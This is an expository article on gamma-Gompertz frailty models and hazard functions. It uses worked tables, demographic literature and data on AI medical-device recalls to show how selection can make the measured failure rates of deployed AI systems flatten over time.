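# Gamma-Gompertz frailty models and the flattening failure rates of deployed AI systems

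## What does it mean for a failure rate to flatten?

A gamma-Gompertz frailty model is a statistical model of how the members of a group fail, die or drop out over time. Each member's risk rises exponentially with age and is multiplied by a fixed factor, called frailty, that differs between members and that nobody observes directly. Demographers use the model because death rates at very old ages often climb more slowly than the earlier pattern would suggest, and sometimes seem to stop climbing. Hartemink, Missov and Caswell (2017) explain in *Stochasticity, heterogeneity, and variance in longevity in human populations* that frail people die earlier, so the less frail make up a growing share of the survivors, and the death rate of an old cohort is lower than the rate extrapolated from younger ages.

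This argument also applies when the members of the population aren't people. Suppose a company installs an AI assistant in 1,000 offices and finds that the share failing each month shrinks over three years. The assistants may have become more reliable, or each one may be as risky as it was on its first day and the worst installations have dropped out. The difference matters to anyone buying a new installation.

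### Hazard, survival and the units still at risk

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit has not failed by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate of failing now, given no failure so far, and the words after the comma matter a great deal. In NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the hazard is like a speedometer reading: it gives the rate at this instant, and units that have already failed no longer count. To estimate the hazard in month 13, NIST divides the failures in that month by the number of units that survived to its start. If 534 AI deployments enter month 13 and 22 of them fail before it ends, the hazard is 22/534, or 4.1% a month. (Dividing by the 1,000 deployments originally installed would give 2.2%, a figure that shrinks over the years merely because few units remain to fail.)

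The units in the denominator form the risk set. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for people who run patient registries, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) define the risk set as everyone who could experience the event at a given moment, and point out that a patient can enter and leave it at any time. An AI system can also enter and leave the risk set. If a bank switches off a fraud detector for a month, the detector cannot fail during that month and should not be counted in the denominator.

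The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t. Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), anyone with a survival curve can work back to the hazard. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall records. The share still free of recalls was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Taking −ln S gives cumulative hazards of 0.035, 0.067 and 0.086. The hazard of a first recall therefore averaged about 3.5% a year in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

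For most of those products, observation ended before any recall. This is called censoring, and it is usual in reliability data. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices from authorization to recall or to 31 August 2024, whichever came first. Of these, 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. For the other 860, the record gives only a lower bound on the time to recall, and for a device authorized in June 2024 that bound is three months at most. The 458-day median doesn't show how long a typical device lasts, because it covers only the 5% that had already failed.

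Discarding the censored units makes things worse. Alligon and colleagues simulated 1,000 lifetimes with a true median of 25 time units and a censoring rate of about 31%. Using only the completed lifetimes, they got a median of 22.1. The Kaplan-Meier estimator gave 25.1. It keeps each unit in the risk set until the unit fails or leaves, and multiplies together the shares of at-risk units that survive each failure time. It assumes that units that leave are no more likely to fail than units that stay. That assumption is violated when a customer cancels an AI service because its answers have been getting worse.

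Failures can also be terminal or recurrent. A terminal failure removes the unit from observation, as when a hospital permanently shuts down a triage tool after a missed diagnosis. After a recurrent failure, the unit stays in use and can fail again, as when a customer-service bot quotes the wrong refund policy but is kept in service. Murris, Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Random survival forests for the analysis of recurrent events for right-censored data*, analyze data that contain both kinds of event, such as repeated hospital stays followed by death.

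In everyday language, "failure rate" can mean either one. Idaho National Laboratory's glossary defines it as the expected number of failures per unit of time for repairable systems and as the hazard for non-repairable ones. NIST's *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models* uses "hazard" only for first failures in populations whose failed members are permanently removed. The distinction matters for the AI medical devices. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls across only 60 devices, about three each. Their survival curve follows each device only until its first recall, so it leaves out later ones.

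### A thousand deployments that never change

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 deployments, 500 each have a 2% chance of failing per month and the other 500 each have a 10% chance. Failures are permanent, nobody repairs or updates anything, and each deployment's risk stays constant. In the first month, an average of 10 low-risk and 50 high-risk deployments fail, so the population hazard (the average monthly failure probability among deployments still running) is 60/1,000, or 6.0%. The table extends this calculation to three years.

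| After | Low-risk left | High-risk left | Total at risk | Failures in the next month | Population hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 500.0 | 500.0 | 1,000.0 | 60.0 | 6.0% |
| 12 months | 392.4 | 141.2 | 533.6 | 22.0 | 4.1% |
| 24 months | 307.9 | 39.9 | 347.8 | 10.1 | 2.9% |
| 36 months | 241.6 | 11.3 | 252.9 | 6.0 | 2.4% |

The low-risk column is 500 × 0.98^t and the high-risk column is 500 × 0.90^t, where t is the number of months elapsed. High-risk deployments make up half of the surviving deployments at the start, 26% after a year and 4% after three years. The population hazard is the average of 2% and 10%, weighted by each type's share of the surviving deployments, so it falls towards 2% but never below it.

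*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the general formula for the hazard of a population made up of two groups. At age x it is π(x)μ₁(x) + (1 − π(x))μ₂(x), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the hazards of the two groups and π(x) is the share of survivors who belong to group 1. The paper's example is relapse among released convicts, former smokers and former drinkers. The observed relapse rate declines with time since release or quitting, and it would decline even if each person's risk were constant, as long as some people had a higher risk than others.

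An evaluator who applied the table's 2.4% failure rate for month 37 to a fresh batch of 1,000 deployments would expect about 250 failures in the first year. About 466 would occur, because the fresh batch still contains the kind of bad installations that have already failed in the old one.

Some early failures are low-risk units that failed by chance. Ten of the 60 failures in the first month come from the low-risk half, and after three years that half has lost 258 of its 500 units. Hartemink and colleagues use the term "individual stochasticity" for this chance variation in failure times among units with identical risks. Selection acts on the differences in risk, but chance makes a single unit's failure time a poor clue to which group it came from.

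### Falling, slowing and levelling off

People use "flattening" for at least three shapes that have different consequences.

If the low-risk deployments in the example never failed, the population hazard would drop to about 0.2% a month after three years and keep falling towards zero. Demographers call this a mover-stayer model, in which part of the population is immune. The survivors would end up almost perfectly safe, whereas the survivors in the table still fail at about 2% a month. A low-risk deployment in the table that has lasted ten years has the same expected remaining life as a new one, 50 months.

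A hazard can also rise ever more slowly without having a ceiling. A hazard that grows with the square root of age might be 1% in month 1, 2% in month 4, 3% in month 9, 5% in month 25 and 6% in month 36. It looks nearly flat on a chart of the third year, but it will eventually pass any given level. Demographers call it deceleration when a rate rises less steeply than its earlier exponential course. In *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration*, Patricio and Missov (2023) note that most studies find deceleration in human death rates at old ages, that these rates can even level off, and that attempts to detect deceleration in real data sometimes fail.

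Deceleration may also be temporary. Vaupel and Yashin mix two groups whose hazards both grow by 4% a year, one starting five times as high as the other. For decades the combined rate rises more slowly than either group's hazard. Once the frailer group has mostly died out, the combined rate starts to climb again and approaches the hazard of the robust group.

A plateau is a population hazard that levels off at a constant value above zero. The 2%/10% example approaches one from above. Old-age mortality, if it has a plateau, approaches it from below, and the gamma-Gompertz model produces this plateau even though each individual's hazard keeps rising. The "bathtub curve" that NIST describes in engineering also has a level stretch. The failure rate starts high, drops over the first weeks or months, stays flat for a long period, and then rises as parts wear out. A population can follow this curve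 even if no single device does. Vaupel and Yashin produce a bathtub from a group in which half the devices are defective and have a constant hazard of 0.14, while the other half have a hazard that rises steadily from near zero, so no device ever becomes safer.

The yearly rates for the AI medical devices, 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.9%, have fallen by less each year, which would fit a decline to zero just as well as a plateau at 0.5%. Lee and colleagues also warn that follow-up is short for devices cleared after 2022, so the later figures rest mostly on older products.

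### Which clock?

Every statement about a failure rate "over time" depends on a clock, and for AI systems there are several in use.

| Clock | Usual unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | A whole fleet or service | Failures per month across all customers of a chatbot |
| Age since deployment | A deployment | Failures in the 13th month after installation |
| Amount of use | A vehicle or a deployment | A robotaxi's failures per million miles |
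| Human task length | A task, with several runs at each | An agent's success on tasks that take a person one hour |

The example of the thousand deployments tracked the failure rate by age. If the operator instead adds 1,000 new deployments with the same mix of risks every month and tracks the whole fleet by calendar date, the failure rate starts at 6.0% and settles at 3.3%, not 2%, because new high-risk deployments keep arriving. The fleet approaches 25,000 low-risk and 5,000 high-risk deployments, with 1,000 failures a month. The rate by calendar date also reflects events that affect deployments of every age at once, such as a change of the underlying model. Engineers treat such changes as a separate subject. The National Academies in the United States, in their treatment of reliability metrics, assign improvement across successive versions of a design to "reliability growth" models.

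Failure rates over calendar time also depend on how much a system is used. In a NIST example, a fuel pump's lifetime depends on its hours of operation. At 800 hours a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years; the same formula gives 63% for an owner who drives twice as much. If use changes over time, the shape of the hazard curve changes too. A chatbot that makes one serious error per 100,000 conversations has a hazard of 0.10 a month while it handles 10,000 conversations a month. If traffic drops to 2,000 conversations a month, the hazard drops to 0.02, even though the error rate per conversation is unchanged.

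*Simulating recurrent event data with hazard functions defined on a total time* distinguishes two ways to measure time when failures recur. Total time runs from the start, while gap time resets after each failure. Suppose the thousand deployments stay in service when they fail. In total time, the rate stays flat at 60 failures a month because no deployment leaves. In gap time, the rate falls. Of every 60 gaps that begin in a given month, 50 belong to high-risk deployments, and 8.7% of all gaps end within a month. Among gaps that have already lasted three years, only 3.5% end within the next month, because long gaps come mostly from low-risk deployments.

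*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, reprinted from 1963) examined the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled times between failures suggested a falling failure rate, but each airplane taken separately had a constant one.

Unlike the other time scales, human task length does not measure the passage of time for the AI system. The evaluation organisation METR gives agents software tasks, normally six runs per task, and plots the probability of success against the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses that time as a proxy for difficulty; the agents usually finish several times faster. Tasks of equal length also differ a lot. Among those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on the older model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always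 failed on another third. Each task has a fixed length, so the curve compares different tasks rather than following one task over time. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve mixes differences between tasks with changes in the hazard within a task. A hazard that seems to fall per human minute is therefore no evidence that a deployment will be safer in its second year than in its first.

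### Explaining the rate and correcting it

A gamma-distributed spread of risk might explain the flattening in AI failure data. The broader claim that some selection occurs is easy to believe and hard to refute. The demography course notes *Mortality plateaus* treat gamma frailty as a null model, which moves the discussion from "it could be selection" to "what if it were selection". Once the distribution of risk is specified, the model predicts a particular curve, which data can contradict.

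An evaluator must also decide how to handle deployments that are missing from the record. Some leave observation before they fail, and others fail before record-keeping begins. Statisticians call the second case left truncation, because the record includes only deployments that survived long enough to enter it. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues, 42% of the units had failed before their observation would have begun, and an analysis that ignored the late entry of the rest overestimated survival.

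## How can rising individual risks add up to a flat population rate?

The gamma-Gompertz model combines a rule from 1825 for how risk grows with age and a 20th-century rule for how much individuals differ.

### Where the model comes from

Benjamin Gompertz, a British mathematician who worked on pricing life annuities, supposed in *On the nature of the function expressive of the law of human mortality* (1825) that people lose an equal proportion of their remaining "power to oppose destruction" in every short interval. The intensity of mortality, now called the hazard, then grows by the same percentage each year. Gompertz admitted that the hypothesis came from the life tables it was meant to explain. It matched them over long stretches of adult life, although the Carlisle table needed one set of constants for ages 10 to 60 and another for ages 60 to 100.

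The same paper contains an early example of a plateau. In the Carlisle table, the numbers of people alive at each age from 92 to 99 are very close to 75, 56, 42, 32, 24, 18, 13 and 10, so about a quarter die each year. Gompertz pointed out that if this continued forever, human age would have no upper limit, but the odds would still be more than a million to one against any of three million 92-year-olds reaching 192. An exponentially rising hazard can't produce a constant death rate like this by itself.

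Rising individual risks can add up to a flat population rate if people differ in their level of risk. The actuary Robert Beard gave each person an exponentially rising hazard, scaled it by a gamma-distributed factor, and obtained a population death rate that levels off. In a 1959 passage quoted in *An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality*, he wrote that a satisfying law of mortality would start from concepts about biological ageing and lead to a realistic distribution of deaths. According to *The Deviant Dynamics*, a 1985 book chapter, several researchers independently discovered the mathematics of such mixed populations. Demographers took up the version in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979), which called the factor frailty and concluded that standard methods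 underestimate how fast individuals age because they ignore it.

*A matrix approach to the statistics of longevity in heterogeneous frailty models* (Caswell, 2014) lists four choices that any model of this family needs: how the baseline risk changes with age, how frailty acts on that risk, whether a unit's frailty changes over time, and how frailty is distributed at the start. In the gamma-Gompertz model, the baseline risk rises exponentially with age, frailty multiplies that risk, each unit's frailty stays fixed, and the initial frailties follow a gamma distribution.

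### From one deployment to the population

Take a deployment with frailty Z. Its hazard at age x is Z·a·exp(bx), where a is the starting hazard of a deployment with frailty 1 and b is the rate at which the hazard grows. Adding this up from age 0 to age x gives Z·H(x), with

H(x) = (a/b)(exp(bx) − 1).

H(x) is the cumulative hazard of a deployment with frailty 1, and a deployment with frailty Z survives to age x with probability exp(−Z·H(x)).

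The share of the whole population that survives is the average of exp(−Z·H) over the starting distribution of frailty. (Mathematicians call this average the Laplace transform of the distribution.) A gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance σ² has a density proportional to z^(k−1)·exp(−kz), where k = 1/σ². Averaging over it gives (k/(k + H))^k, which is the same as

S(x) = (1 + σ²H(x))^(−1/σ²).

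The course notes *Mortality plateaus* show this simply for the case where k is a whole number. A gamma variable is then the sum of k independent exponential variables. Each contributes a factor of k/(k + H) to the average, so the average is (k/(k + H))^k.

At age x, the number of survivors with frailty z is proportional to the starting density times the chance of surviving, or z^(k−1)·exp(−kz)·exp(−zH), which simplifies to z^(k−1)·exp(−(k + H)z). This is another gamma distribution with the same k. Its mean is k/(k + H), or 1/(1 + σ²H), so the average frailty of the survivors falls as H grows. The variance falls in proportion to the square of the mean. Their ratio is therefore σ² at every age, which means the survivors differ as much relative to their average as the original population did.

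The population hazard is the baseline hazard multiplied by the survivors' average frailty:

population hazard = a·exp(bx) / (1 + σ²H(x)).

At high ages, both the top and the bottom of this fraction grow like exp(bx). The bottom is then roughly (σ²a/b)·exp(bx), so a cancels and the fraction settles at b/σ². The starting hazard a affects how soon the population reaches the plateau but not the plateau's height.

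*Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) gives a more general formula. In any mixed population, the change in the population hazard equals the average change in the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards among the survivors. The first term comes from ageing and the second from selection. In the gamma-Gompertz model, the population hazard grows at the rate b − σ² × (population hazard), so growth slows as this hazard rises and stops when the hazard reaches b/σ². Each surviving unit's hazard still grows at rate b. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (Patricio and Missov, 2026) interprets the plateaus of human cohorts in the same way.

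### A worked example

Suppose a deployment with frailty 1 starts with a hazard of a = 0.01 per month, and the frailty variance is 0.5. Each deployment's hazard grows at a rate of b = 0.1 per month, so it doubles about every seven months. The plateau is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 per month. The table tracks 1,000 deployments that are never repaired or replaced.

| Month | Hazard at frailty 1 | Survivors' average frailty | Population hazard | Still running |
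|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 0.033 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 803 |
| 24 | 0.110 | 0.67 | 0.073 | 444 |
| 36 | 0.366 | 0.36 | 0.132 | 129 |
| 48 | 1.215 | 0.14 | 0.173 | 20 |
| 60 | 4.034 | 0.05 | 0.191 | 2 |

(A hazard above 1 is not a mistake. It is a rate per month, and at month 48 it leaves a deployment with frailty 1 about a 28% chance of lasting another month.)

At month 48 the population hazard is about a seventh of the hazard at frailty 1, because almost no deployments with frailty 1 are left. If all 1,000 deployments had started with frailty 1, each would have had about a six in a million chance of surviving that long. The 20 that remain have an average frailty of 0.14, and only about 3% of the original deployments had a frailty that low. Even a deployment with a frailty of 0.14 had only an 18% chance of reaching month 48, so survival depended on luck as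 well as low frailty.

By then, ageing and selection nearly balance. Rising individual hazards add about 0.017 a month to the population hazard, and selection subtracts about 0.015. The units failing at this stage are robust compared with the original population. Vaupel and colleagues showed that, with gamma frailty, units failing at any age are on average (1 + σ²) times as frail as the units at risk. In the example, average frailty is 1.5 for the first failures and 0.21 for failures at month 48.

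Only 2% of the deployments are left at month 48, when the hazard is still below 90% of its plateau. It reaches that level in month 51, with 11 deployments still running. In the model, when a is small compared with the plateau, the share of units left at that level is roughly 0.1^(1/σ²). For σ² = 1 that is about one in ten, for σ² = 0.5 one in a hundred, and for σ² = 0.2 one in 100,000. An operator with 1,000 deployments and a frailty variance of 0.2 would see the hazard's rise slow but would not see the plateau. Human records are also sparse at the oldest ages. Patricio and Missov report that most populations' cohorts have fewer than ten deaths at each year of age above about 108.

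The frailty variance σ² describes the population at the start of the record. *Shifting attention to old age* (2019) points out that a sample observed from a later age is less heterogeneous. In the example, the variance among survivors has dropped from 0.5 to 0.22 by month 24, but their average frailty has dropped too. If an evaluator begins the record at month 24 and rescales that average to 1, the same model fits with the same b, the same σ² of 0.5 and a new starting hazard of 0.073, so the plateau stays at 0.2.

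### The same spread with other kinds of ageing

The gamma distribution doesn't produce a plateau by itself. If the individual hazard stays constant at a, then H(x) = ax and the population hazard is a/(1 + σ²ax), which falls towards zero. The failure times then follow a Lomax distribution, also called Pareto type II. With a = 0.06 and σ² = 0.5, the population hazard falls from 6% to 1.3% a month over ten years.

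In the two-group example of 2% and 10% monthly risks, the population hazard never fell below 2%, even though the average risk was also 6% and the frailty variance was almost the same (0.44). The difference comes from the lowest frailty in each population. Half of the deployments in the two-group example had a frailty of one third, and none had less. A gamma distribution extends to zero, so there are always some safer units whose share of the survivors can grow, however long the operator waits.

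Engineers often model wear with a Weibull hazard, which rises or falls as a power of age. If the individual hazard is c·p·x^(p−1), the cumulative hazard is H(x) = c·x^p, and the population hazard at high ages is close to p/(σ²x). When p is above 1, every individual hazard keeps rising with age, but the population hazard rises only until σ²H = p − 1 and then falls. Gamma-mixed Weibull lifetimes follow a Burr distribution. *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions* (2021) studies more general matrix versions of these mixtures and shows that with a Weibull baseline the share of survivors shrinks only as a power of time.

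The next table uses σ² = 0.5 throughout. The individual hazards are for a deployment with frailty 1. The Weibull case has p = 2, so the individual hazard rises linearly.

| Individual hazard | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 96 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.06 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Weibull, 0.005x | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0 |
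| Gompertz, 0.01·exp(0.1x) | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.132 | 0.173 | 0.200 | 0.2 |

The Weibull population's hazard peaks in the third year before falling, but it stays at about 0.07 throughout that year, so an analyst could easily mistake the peak for a plateau. The share of units still running drops from 34% to 15% over the year, which leaves far more data on this false plateau than on the real one in the bottom row.

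The exponential hazard gives a real plateau and the other two don't because, under gamma frailty, the population hazard can stay flat above zero only if individuals have a Gompertz hazard. Suppose the population hazard is constant at some level m > 0 from a certain age on. The hazard at frailty 1 must then equal m(1 + σ²H), by the formula for the population hazard. That hazard is also the rate at which H grows, so 1 + σ²H grows exponentially at the rate σ²m, and the individual hazard grows at the same rate. Calling that rate b gives m = b/σ² again.

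For the population hazard to approach a plateau, individual hazards only have to approach exponential growth. If their percentage growth rate falls toward zero, as it does for the Weibull hazard, the population hazard also falls to zero. It rises without limit if that growth rate does. Gamma frailty would therefore pull the population hazard down to zero even if every deployment's hazard levelled off at its own ceiling.

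### Why a gamma distribution?

Frailty models use the gamma distribution largely because it is convenient. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* cites its short formulas for survival and hazard, and the fact that survivors' frailty is still gamma-distributed at every later age. Vaupel and Missov add that the distribution can take many shapes, from a steep decline to something close to a normal curve. These reasons are not evidence that real frailties follow a gamma distribution.

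A better argument is that the survivors' frailty may come to look like a gamma distribution even if the starting frailty doesn't. Abbring and van den Berg (2007), in *The Unobserved Heterogeneity Distribution in Duration Analysis*, proved this for a large class of models in which frailty multiplies the hazard, and described the convergence as often rapid. Missov and Vaupel (2015), in *Mortality implications of mortality plateaus*, build on this result in a survey of all the frailty models that generate plateaus. The result requires the starting density f(z) to be "regularly varying" at zero, which roughly means that it behaves like a power of z very close to zero. More exactly, for every positive c, the ratio f(cz)/f(z) must approach a fixed power of c as z shrinks to zero.

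Among survivors, the density of frailty z is proportional to the starting density times exp(−zH). As H grows, the exponential factor removes nearly all frailties much larger than 1/H, so eventually only the shape of the starting distribution near zero matters. If the starting density is roughly proportional to z^(k−1) there, the survivors' density approaches a gamma density, proportional to z^(k−1)·exp(−Hz).

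Uniform, exponential and Weibull distributions of frailty all meet the condition if they start at zero. A lognormal distribution fails because its density near zero vanishes faster than any power of z. Any distribution whose lowest frailty is above zero also fails, including the two-group example.

The result applies broadly, but the plateau is not always b/σ². Its height is k·b, where k depends on the shape of the frailty density near zero, and outside the gamma family k need not equal one over the variance. The next table keeps the Gompertz hazard of the worked example (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) and changes only the spread of frailty. The middle column uses the same gamma distribution but leaves out deployments with a frailty below 0.1, which are less than 2% of the total.

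| Month | Gamma, σ² = 0.5 | Same gamma, nothing below 0.1 | Uniform from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 24 | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 36 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.102 |
| 48 | 0.173 | 0.244 | 0.101 |
| 60 | 0.191 | 0.517 | 0.100 |
| Limit | 0.2 | none | 0.1 |

The three populations are almost indistinguishable for the first two years, when more than half of the failures happen, but then they diverge sharply. The uniform distribution has a variance of one third, so applying b/σ² to it would give a plateau of 0.3, three times the true value. The gamma population without its most robust 2% has no plateau, and by month 60 its hazard is more than two and a half times that of the full gamma population.

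*Feed-Forward Panel Estimation for Discrete-time Survival Analysis of Recurrent Events with Frailty* (2024) defends the gamma choice partly on the ground that survival data rarely hold enough information to contradict it. That is reassuring when the goal is a smooth description of the first two years, but it is a reason for caution when predicting the fifth. It also leaves open what failure times can confirm at all.

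Numerical work on the model is also sensitive to the low end of the frailty range. Caswell divides frailty into classes and has to set the lowest at about one ten-millionth, because individuals with very low frailty survive so long. The high end matters much less because individuals with very high frailty soon die.

The gamma-Gompertz model assumes that some frailties are close to zero. *Mortality plateaus* lists this as a problem, because people who survive to the plateau would have had implausibly low death rates when they were younger. According to the same notes, if the lowest frailty is above zero, the population hazard can level off only if individual hazards do too. For example, if frailty lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and the hazard at frailty 1 levels off at 1, the population hazard levels off at 0.7. So when the population rate is flat, a surviving unit's risk is still climbing exponentially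 if frailties extend down to zero as in a gamma distribution, but has stopped climbing if the lowest frailty is above zero.

For AI deployments, a near-zero frailty would describe an installation that practically never fails, even when it is old. That is hard to believe if all installations run on the same underlying model and share its faults. A common fix is to add a constant hazard c, representing the shared risks, to every unit's own hazard. William Makeham, another British actuary, proposed this term for human mortality in 1860. Frailty then multiplies only the ageing part of the risk, so a unit whose ageing risk is close to zero can still fail. *Boundary inference for the Makeham term in mortality models* (2026) notes that under gamma frailty the constant raises the plateau from b/σ² to b/σ² + c, whereas in a plain Gompertz model it becomes negligible at the oldest ages. A shared risk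 of 0.02 a month would lift the plateau in the worked example from 0.20 to 0.22 and cut the number of deployments still running at month 48 from 20 to 8.

### Does frailty multiply the risk or speed up the clock?

Frailty can add to the hazard instead of multiplying it. In an additive model, each unit has its own constant extra risk on top of a hazard that all units share. Selection can remove the units with the most extra risk, but it doesn't change the shared hazard, so the population's failure rate levels off only if the shared hazard does.

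In an accelerated failure time model, frailty multiplies the rate at which a unit ages. A deployment with frailty 2 is as worn after 12 months as one with frailty 1 is after 24 months. A deployment with frailty Z has hazard Z·h(Zx) at age x, where h is the hazard at frailty 1. Missov and Vaupel found that multiplicative and additive models can generate mortality plateaus, but accelerated failure time models cannot.

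As time passes, units with a high effective age, Z·x, fail. If the distribution of frailty Z behaves like a gamma distribution near zero, the effective ages of the survivors settle into a stable pattern. Survivors at month 200 are then about as worn as survivors at month 100 were, but they age half as fast, so they fail half as often per calendar month. The population hazard therefore eventually falls in proportion to 1/x. If Z instead has a minimum above zero and h keeps rising, the population hazard eventually rises too.

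This matters for AI systems because some deployments are used more than others. Suppose an assistant's risk per request grows with the number of requests it has already handled, and some offices send ten times as many requests as others. The assistants have the same risk at the same age if age is counted in requests, but if it is counted in months, they follow the accelerated model, and selection among them can't produce a lasting plateau. The multiplicative model fits better if one office's assistant is riskier than another's at every age, for example because its staff ask harder questions.

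Missov and Vaupel also conclude that, once a population has reached a plateau, the gamma-Gompertz model is the only meaningful solution. The qualifier "meaningful" is needed because other solutions exist. Vaupel and Missov show that a plateau requires the growth rate of the baseline hazard to equal the height of the plateau times the squared relative spread of the survivors' frailty, and infinitely many pairs of hazard and frailty distribution satisfy this. They single out two with a straightforward interpretation: a population of identical units with a constant hazard, and gamma frailty with a Gompertz hazard.

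All of these results also assume that frailty is fixed for life. This assumption, questioned in the course notes, is harder to defend for software than for people, because a vendor can change the risk of every running deployment with one update.

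## Can failure times alone show that selection caused the flattening?

Failure times alone can't show that selection caused the flattening if each unit contributes only one failure time. Any frailty variance is compatible with any population curve unless we know how individual risk changes with age.

### One curve, any amount of frailty

Write m(x) for the population hazard at age x and M(x) for that hazard added up from age 0, so that a share exp(−M(x)) of the units is still running. Under gamma frailty this share also equals (1 + σ²H(x))^(−1/σ²), where H is the cumulative hazard of a unit with frailty 1. Equating the two expressions gives

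1 + σ²H(x) = exp(σ²M(x)).

The individual hazard h(x) at frailty 1 is the rate at which H grows. Differentiating both sides and dividing by σ² gives

h(x) = m(x)·exp(σ²M(x)).

The right-hand side is never negative, so it is a valid hazard for any observed m and any σ². An analyst can pick any σ², compute h, and recover the observed curve exactly, so no test of fit can favour one σ² over another. Vaupel and Missov give the same relation solved for the population hazard, which equals the individual hazard times the surviving share to the power σ².

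Suppose 1,000 AI assistants fail at a flat rate of 5% a month for three years, which leaves 165 running. Then M(x) = 0.05x, and the individual hazard is 0.05·exp(0.05σ²x).

| Frailty variance | Monthly growth of individual hazard | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 30.2% |

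All three rows imply the same failures in the record, and a new batch with the same mix of frailties would also fail at 5% a month in each case. The rows differ in what would happen if the operator changed something. Suppose reinstalling a three-year-old assistant returned it to its day-one condition but left its frailty unchanged. The survivors' hazard would stay at 5% a month if σ² is 0, but drop to 2.0% if σ² is 0.5 and to 0.8% if σ² is 1. If the operator had instead always restarted failed assistants rather than retiring them, without undoing their ageing, there would have been no selection, and the failure rate in month 36 would be 5%, 12.3% or 30.2% for the same three values of σ².

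This problem also arises with frailty distributions other than the gamma. Butt and Haberman (2004), in *Application of Frailty-Based Mortality Models Using Generalized Linear Models*, summarise a proof by the demographer Jan Hoem that many combinations of frailty distribution and individual hazard produce the same death rates. They also report that death rates alone can't distinguish frailty that stays fixed for life from frailty that changes.

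A larger sample would not help either. Butt and Haberman's largest dataset covers about a million deaths among insured British men, over 69 million years of exposure. The gamma-Gompertz model fitted their data reasonably well, with a frailty variance of roughly 0.2. But they warn that a good fit doesn't show that the model's assumptions are valid, since other assumptions can produce the same curve.

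Estimating a frailty variance, such as 0.2, depends on assuming that individual hazards rise exponentially. Heckman and Taber's *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis* lists results showing that single failure times can be enough if the analyst fixes the form of the individual hazard, for example as Gompertz, and restricts the average and spread of frailty. In the gamma-Gompertz model, σ² is estimated from the bend in the population curve, which starts out growing at a rate close to b and slows down faster when σ² is larger. The curve in the 5% example is flat from the start, so it has no bend. Every row of the table above fits it with a Gompertz hazard and gamma frailty (or none), so even this strong assumption leaves σ² undetermined.

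Outside knowledge can still make some values of σ² hard to believe. Selection lowers the population hazard only as units fail, so its effect is small when few have failed, unless σ² is large. When 5% of units have failed and σ² is 1, for example, selection has lowered the hazard by only 5%. In Lee and colleagues' recall data on AI medical devices, the yearly hazard fell from 3.5% to 0.9% while about 92% of the devices remained free of recalls. A model with constant individual hazards and gamma frailty fits all three published survival figures almost perfectly, but only if σ² is about 23. About two thirds of the devices would then have less than a thousandth of the average risk. Someone who knows the devices might be able to judge whether that is plausible, but the recall dates alone are not enough to tell.

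### Other processes that flatten a curve

A lowest-risk group with a constant hazard can flatten the curve without any ageing, as in the earlier example with monthly risks of 2% and 10%. When individual hazards are constant, the population hazard can fall or stay flat but never rise, because only selection changes it. Zhao applies this to AI agents, concluding that a hazard that rises at first can't come from a mixture of constant hazards. But a hazard that never rises doesn't show that individual hazards are constant, because ageing units can also produce one, as in the 5% example.

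Individual hazards may also level off. Vaupel and Yashin describe a machine that works as long as either of its two independent components works. One component fails at a constant rate of 0.10 and the other at 0.05. If these are monthly rates, the machine's hazard starts at zero, reaches 4.5% after ten months and 5.5% after thirty, and then settles towards 5%. The curve rises and flattens much as it does for a gamma-Gompertz population, even though every machine is identical and no component wears out. An AI service with a main model and a backup could behave the same way. To detect this, an evaluator could run near-identical copies under the same conditions. The curve would still flatten if individual hazards level off, but selection would have almost no effect because the copies would barely differ.

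Repair and debugging can also lower the rate, and new installations give the best evidence of whether they did. In the 2%/10% example, the population hazard after three years is 2.4%. A new batch would start at 6% if selection caused the decline, but near 2.4% if the vendor had fixed bugs in software that all customers share. If engineers instead tune each installation to its own office, a new batch starts at 6% under either explanation. The evaluator would then need either the repair log, to check whether an installation's minor errors drop after each repair, or a random group of installations that nobody tunes.

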